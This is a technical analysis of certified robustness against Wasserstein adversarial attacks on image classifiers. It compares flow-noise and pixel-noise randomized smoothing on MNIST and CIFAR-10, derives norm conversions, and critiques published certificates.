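Each difference $e_j-e_i$ has one entry of −1 and one of +1, so its L1 norm is 2 and its L2 norm is $\sqrt2$. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The L1 change is therefore at most twice the mass that moves, and the L2 change at most $\sqrt2$ times that mass. All of this mass travels at least one pixel, so W1 is at least as large as the mass that moves. This gives

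$$\|x'-x\|_1\le 2\,W_1(x,x')\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|x'-x\|_2\le\sqrt2\,W_1(x,x').$$

Levine and Feizi prove the L1 inequality in much the same way, and replacing the L1 norm of $e_j-e_i$ with its L2 norm gives the L2 inequality. Both hold for L1 and L2 ground distances, and become equalities when all the moved mass goes from one pixel to a neighbour. For example, moving 0.1 this way gives a W1 of 0.1, an L1 change of 0.2 and an L2 change of 0.141.

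To bound W1 from the L1 change, leave in place all the mass that the two images share. What remains is a surplus on some pixels and an equal shortage on others, and each is half of the L1 change. No mass has to travel farther than the image's diameter $D$, the distance between opposite corners, so

$$W_1(x,x')\le\frac D2\,\|x'-x\|_1.$$

With the L2 ground distance, $D$ is 38.2 for MNIST and 43.8 for CIFAR-10. This inequality applies only when the two images have equal mass, which for colour images means equal mass in each channel.

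Published Lp radii refer to raw pixel values between 0 and 1, so the conversion also has to divide by the image's total brightness $M$. An L1 radius of $r$ gives a Wasserstein radius of $r/(2M)$, and an L2 radius of $r$ gives $r/(\sqrt2 M)$. The average $M$ is about 102 on MNIST and 1,454 on CIFAR-10.

Conversely, a Wasserstein radius of $R$ gives an L1 radius of only $2MR/D$. The best median flow-space radius on CIFAR-10, 0.000223, becomes an L1 radius of 0.015 for an average photograph. That is fewer than four brightness steps out of 255, shared among all 3,072 pixel values, and it covers only changes that preserve each channel's total. On MNIST, the median of 0.0132 becomes 0.071, or 18 steps. The loss is so large because L1 distance doesn't depend on how far brightness moves, so an L1 attacker can move it between opposite corners as easily as between neighboring pixels, while a Wasserstein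 certificate allows very little movement over that distance.

L-infinity certificates convert poorly to Wasserstein certificates, and vice versa. An L-infinity radius of $r$ gives a Wasserstein radius of $r/M$, so a proof for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would certify a Wasserstein radius of only about 0.00002. Smoothing is also a bad way to get such a proof, because Yang and colleagues show that it cannot use vote shares alone to certify useful L-infinity radii beyond the order of $1/\sqrt d$ for an image with $d$ pixel values.

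Converting a certificate from one norm to another is common. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that L2 guarantees from Gaussian smoothing have given state-of-the-art results for L-infinity when converted by norm inequalities.

### The baseline on MNIST

Levine and Feizi tested the L1 conversion themselves. They added independent Laplace noise to every pixel, trained the base classifier on that noise, and halved the resulting L1 radius. With the same 2019 formula as for flows, the Wasserstein radius is

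$$R_{\text{pixel}}=\frac{\sigma}{4\sqrt2}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is smaller than the flow-space radius by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at equal $\sigma$ and $p$. The pixel-space certificate loses a factor of 2 in the conversion from L1, while the flow-space certificate loses only $\sqrt2$ in the conversion between ground distances.

The measured advantage of flow noise is larger than that. The last column of the next table gives the ratio of the flow-space median to the pixel-space median.

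| σ | Base accuracy, pixel noise (%) | Base accuracy, flow noise (%) | Median radius, pixel noise | Advantage of flow noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.47 | 97.94 | 0.0062 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 89.32 | 94.95 | 0.0053 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 67.08 | 79.72 | 0.0030 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 33.80 | 43.67 | 0 | n/a |

At their best noise levels, flow noise certifies 0.0132 and pixel noise 0.0062, a ratio of 2.1. The additional gain arises because the base classifier's votes agree more often under flow noise. At $\sigma=0.01$, inverting the formulas gives a lower limit on $p$ for the median digit of about 0.95 under pixel noise and 0.995 under flow noise.

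Pixel noise did best at $\sigma=0.005$, the lowest level that Levine and Feizi tried. A lower level might have been better, but not by much. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius under pixel noise is at most $1.43\sigma$, which is 0.0072 at $\sigma=0.005$ and less at lower levels. A level between 0.005 and 0.01 could be slightly better than either, but the same is true between the levels tested for flow noise.

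The older formula does not bias the comparison either. With the same votes, the tight Laplace formula raises the best pixel-space median to about 0.0112 and the flow-space median to 0.0230, and their ratio stays at 2.1.

### Why flow noise is easier to classify

Flow noise has a variance of $4\sigma^2$ at each interior pixel, compared with $\sigma^2$ for pixel noise, so a single interior pixel is harder to read. Accuracy is still better under flow noise, which Levine and Feizi attribute to networks often depending on larger features, such as whether a region contains part of a stroke.

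Pixel noise adds $k^2$ independent draws to the total brightness of a $k$ by $k$ patch of pixels, with a total variance of $k^2\sigma^2$. Under flow noise, mass that moves between two pixels in the patch does not change the total. Only the $4k$ flows across the patch's edge change it, so the variance is $4k\sigma^2$, which grows with the perimeter rather than the area.

| Patch | Variance, pixel noise | Variance, flow noise |
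|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | $\sigma^2$ | $4\sigma^2$ |
| 2 × 2 | $4\sigma^2$ | $8\sigma^2$ |
| 4 × 4 | $16\sigma^2$ | $16\sigma^2$ |
| 10 × 10 | $100\sigma^2$ | $40\sigma^2$ |

At equal $\sigma$, flow noise is worse than pixel noise for patches smaller than 4 by 4 and better for larger ones. But pixel noise needs a $\sigma$ that is $\sqrt2$ times larger to certify the same Wasserstein radius from the same votes. This doubles its variance on a $k$ by $k$ patch to $2k^2\sigma^2$ and lowers the break-even size to 2 by 2. For a pen stroke 3 pixels wide and 15 long, the variance is then $90\sigma^2$ with pixel noise and $36\sigma^2$ with flow noise.

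The same argument works for any pattern, not only for square patches. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$. A flow between neighbours $i$ and $j$ changes the sum by the flow times $w_j-w_i$, so the variance of the sum under each kind of noise is

$$\text{flow: }\ \sigma^2\sum_{i\sim j}(w_i-w_j)^2,\qquad\qquad\text{pixel: }\ \sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2,$$

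where $i\sim j$ runs over all pairs of neighbours. In matrix form, the covariance of the flow noise is $\sigma^2AA^{\mathsf T}$, where $A$ is the matrix that turns flows into pixel changes. The product $AA^{\mathsf T}$ is the Laplacian matrix of the pixel grid. It has each pixel's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 everywhere else. (The name is a coincidence. The matrix would be the same for Gaussian or uniform flows.)

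The formula shows that flow noise hardly disturbs a pattern whose weights change slowly across the image. On a 28-by-28 grid, the slowest wave is a gradual fade from one side to the other, and its noise variance is $0.013\sigma^2$ under flow noise and $\sigma^2$ under pixel noise (for weights whose squares add up to 1). The finest checkerboard has a variance of nearly $8\sigma^2$ under flow noise. For horizontal and vertical waves, the two kinds of noise give equal variance at a wavelength of six pixels, or four pixels if both methods certify the same radius. Flow noise adds almost four times as much variance in total as pixel noise, but most of it falls on fine detail. Photographs and digits have most of their contrast in coarse structure, so a network can still recognise them.

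This distribution of noise suits the threat model. A Wasserstein attacker has to move mass a long way to change a coarse feature, which quickly uses up the budget, so the classifier needs little noise on coarse features. Pixel noise protects coarse and fine features equally. A pixel-space certificate for a Wasserstein radius of 0.01 also covers an attacker who moves 1% of the mass from one corner of the image to the opposite corner, which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.38 on MNIST. This extra protection lowers the classifier's accuracy, although the threat model does not require it.

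Levine and Feizi offer the patch argument only as a plausible intuition, and no experiment isolates the effect. The effect also depends on the data, and pixel noise could work better for a task that relies on texture two or three pixels across, such as telling fabrics apart.

### Later pixel-space certificates on CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi did not publish a pixel-space baseline for CIFAR-10. A few months later, Yang and colleagues published L1 certificates that can serve as one. With uniform noise on every pixel, their classifiers certify 51% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L1 radius of 1.5.

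For a photograph of average mass (1454), an L1 change of 1.5 converts to a Wasserstein budget of $1.5/(2\times1454)$, or 0.00052. We can check this by working backwards. An attacker with this budget can move $0.00052\times1454$, or 0.75 units of brightness, by one pixel. This lowers one pixel value by 0.75 and raises another by the same amount, so the L1 change is 1.5.

The result is 2.3 times the flow-space median of 0.000223, and it would still exceed that median without the conversion's main assumption. A completely white CIFAR-10 image has the largest possible mass, 3,072, and at that mass the L1 radius of 1.5 still gives a Wasserstein radius of 0.000244. At least 51% of the test images are therefore classified correctly with a Wasserstein certificate larger than 0.000223, however bright they are. This assumes only that the radii refer to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual.

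The next table gives this conversion and several others. All the Wasserstein radii for pixel-space methods are calculated from published Lp results. The last column is calculated for a completely white image, so each radius holds for every image counted in its row.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Images certified (%) | Published Lp radius | W1 at average mass | W1 at maximum mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow noise, Laplace, 2019 formula | 50 | n/a | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
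| Flow noise, same votes, tight formula | 50 | n/a | 0.00038 | 0.00038 |
| Pixel noise, Laplace, tight formula | 61 | L1, 0.5 | 0.00017 | 0.00008 |
| Pixel noise, Laplace, tight formula | 39 | L1, 1.0 | 0.00034 | 0.00016 |
| Pixel noise, uniform | 51 | L1, 1.5 | 0.00052 | 0.00024 |
| Pixel noise, Gaussian, ensemble of networks | 48 | L2, 0.5 | 0.00024 | 0.00012 |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | 56 | L2, 0.42 | 0.00021 | 0.00010 |

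The Laplace rows give the fairest comparison of pixel noise and flow noise, because both use the same distribution and the same tight formula. Pixel noise certifies half of the images at an L1 radius of roughly 0.75, by interpolation, which is equivalent to 0.00026 for an image of average mass. Flow noise reaches 0.00038, about 1.5 times as far. The 2020 result therefore certifies more than flow-space smoothing because of its uniform noise and better formula. It did not show that adding noise to pixels is better than adding it to flows, and uniform noise works on flows as well.

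The ratio of 1.5 is close to the $\sqrt2$ that the formulas predict, so CIFAR-10 shows little sign of the further gain seen on MNIST, perhaps because fine detail matters more in small photographs than in digits. But differences between the experiments could easily hide an effect of this size. The pixel-space results come from different networks, and Yang and colleagues computed their certificates from 100,000 noisy copies, ten times as many as Levine and Feizi used, though neither group used adversarial training.

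The conversion is also uncertain because it uses the average image mass, while the true Wasserstein radius is larger for dark images and smaller for bright ones. If the images with large L1 radii tend to be bright, the converted median is too high. Only the radii in the last column avoid this problem.

The converted certificate also covers more perturbations than the flow-space one. An L1 radius of 1.5 covers moving 0.75 units of brightness any distance, or adding 1.5 units without removing any elsewhere. For an average photograph, the median flow-space certificate covers moving 0.32 units to neighbouring pixels, or about 0.007 units to the opposite corner. Of the published methods, smoothing with uniform pixel noise would therefore give more protection on CIFAR-10, even if Wasserstein attacks were the only concern.

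### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

The published median certified radius in flow space on CIFAR-10 is equivalent, at average mass, to an L2 radius of 0.46, or 0.78 with the tight formula. To do as well, an L2 method has to certify half of the test images at the corresponding radius.

Lipschitz networks come close to the lower figure. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, a single forward pass gives a certified L2 radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by $\sqrt2$. The largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, has 512 million parameters and was trained with additional images from a diffusion model. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, and it certifies 55.8% of test images at an L2 radius of 108/255, or 0.42. This radius converts to 0.00021, just below the flow-space median, but the smoothed classifier with that median is only 77.6% accurate.

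Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that a Lipschitz network's certificate is deterministic. Each of Levine and Feizi's radii, by contrast, has up to a 5% chance of being too large and takes 11,000 passes through the network to compute. Someone who needs to certify CIFAR-10 images against small Wasserstein changes would reasonably accept a 7% smaller radius to avoid that risk and computation.

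The smoothing methods with the best L2 results now remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) improves on an earlier version of this approach by up to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model misjudges the noise and so returns images unlike those the classifier trained on. They search for the noise that causes the most damaging errors and train the classifier on the results. This gave new best L2 results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

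*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses a separate noise level for each image. One smoothed classifier selects the level and certifies a radius within which that level stays the same. A second then labels the image using that level and certifies its own radius, and the smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole method. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, using about 60% more computation.

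In a comparison that fixes $\sigma$ at 0.5 for every method, an ensemble of networks with ordinary Gaussian smoothing already certifies 48% of images at a radius of 0.5. The newer methods are stronger in this range, so the best L2 certificates probably now exceed the published flow-space median for an image of average mass. It is less clear whether they also exceed the tight-formula median of 0.00038, because that requires certifying half of the images at a radius of 0.78.

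Most of these improvements could carry over to flows. Sun and colleagues' argument, for example, does not depend on the norm. Wherever the noise level is constant, the classifier is an ordinary smoothed classifier, so any certificate for such a classifier applies. Denoising would first require training a denoiser on flow noise.

Levine and Feizi reported in 2021 that, for L1, splitting noise gives substantially larger certificates than uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without sampling error. Each additional 0.1 of L1 radius adds 0.000034 to the Wasserstein radius at average mass, so the lead of pixel-space smoothing is now larger than the table shows. This improvement is harder to carry over to flow-space smoothing, because splitting noise conflicts with circulations in two dimensions.

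### Two sets of figures that need care

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the highest L1 figures, with 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3.0. Taken at face value, this result converts to a Wasserstein radius of 0.00103, nearly five times the flow-space median. However, its guarantee is much weaker than those above.

The method does not run the network on noisy images. It runs it once on the clean image and approximates what noise would do:

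1. It treats the part of the network before the last layer as linear around the image.
2. It treats the resulting scores as Gaussian.
3. It replaces the distribution of class probabilities that follows from those scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1.
4. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the top class wins, and computes a lower limit on $p$ in the usual way.

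The confidence limit in the last step covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes. The paper bounds the error of the third step only when the scores vary little under noise, and it gives no bound for the linear approximation. The noise is also not small. At $\sigma=0.5$, it typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of 28, which is 56 times the L2 radius of 0.5 in the paper's table. The derivation also assumes Gaussian noise, so the L1 figures go beyond the theory. The paper leaves other noise distributions to future work, which partly acknowledges this.

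The paper's own tables suggest that the approximation fails. The approximate method uses a network trained without noise. When ordinary smoothing takes actual votes from a network also trained without noise, at the same noise level, accuracy before any attack is 8.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The approximate method reports 85.4%, so its figure cannot reflect how such a network votes on noisy images.

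The certificate could not apply to the network's answer on the clean image. Wu and colleagues' exact attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 30% at a Wasserstein radius of 0.001, where this method would certify about 81%. The networks differ, but their architectures are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The method's certified accuracies are better read as estimates from a simplified model of the network and should not count as certificates in this comparison.

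The same paper lists 78.4% at an L2 radius of 0.5 for UCAN, the method of *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), which gives different pixels different amounts of noise. That would convert to a radius of 0.00024 for more than three quarters of CIFAR-10 images. However, the UCAN paper reports radii scaled either by the smallest noise level of any pixel or by the geometric mean of all the levels, which is larger. Only the smaller radius is safe to convert, because an attacker can concentrate the change on the pixels with the least noise. The table labels the figure only as an L2 radius, so it is unclear which of the two it is.

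### Is flow noise better?

Flow noise is better in principle against a Wasserstein threat because its certificate loses less when converted to a Wasserstein certificate, and because the noise leaves coarse structure nearly intact. In the closest available comparisons, where both methods use Laplace noise and the tight formula, flow noise certifies about twice the radius that pixel noise does on MNIST and about 1.5 times on CIFAR-10.

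A theorem of Yang and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They show that the best noise for a norm has level sets shaped like the norm's Wulff crystal, which is the sum of line segments along the corners of the norm's unit ball. For L1, each corner changes a single pixel, and the segments add up to a cube. For W1 with the L1 ground distance, each corner moves one unit of mass between two neighbouring pixels, and the segments add up to exactly the set of changes that flows between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ can produce. The theorem may not apply here, however, because it covers norms that Yang and colleagues call "nice", and W1 on a grid with borders may not be symmetric enough to qualify.

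In the published results, flow noise leads only on MNIST, where its one direct competitor is the baseline from the same paper. To match its median there, a pixel-space method would have to certify half of the digits at an L1 radius of 2.7 or an L2 radius of 1.9. On CIFAR-10, flow noise has been behind since 2020. In pixel space, replacing Laplace noise with uniform noise roughly doubled the median L1 radius, from about 0.75 to just over 1.5. The same proportional gain in flow space would raise the median from 0.00038 to nearly 0.0008, above the 0.00052 for uniform pixel noise. Summing several flows at each pixel would probably reduce the gain, but a 40% gain would be enough to regain the lead.
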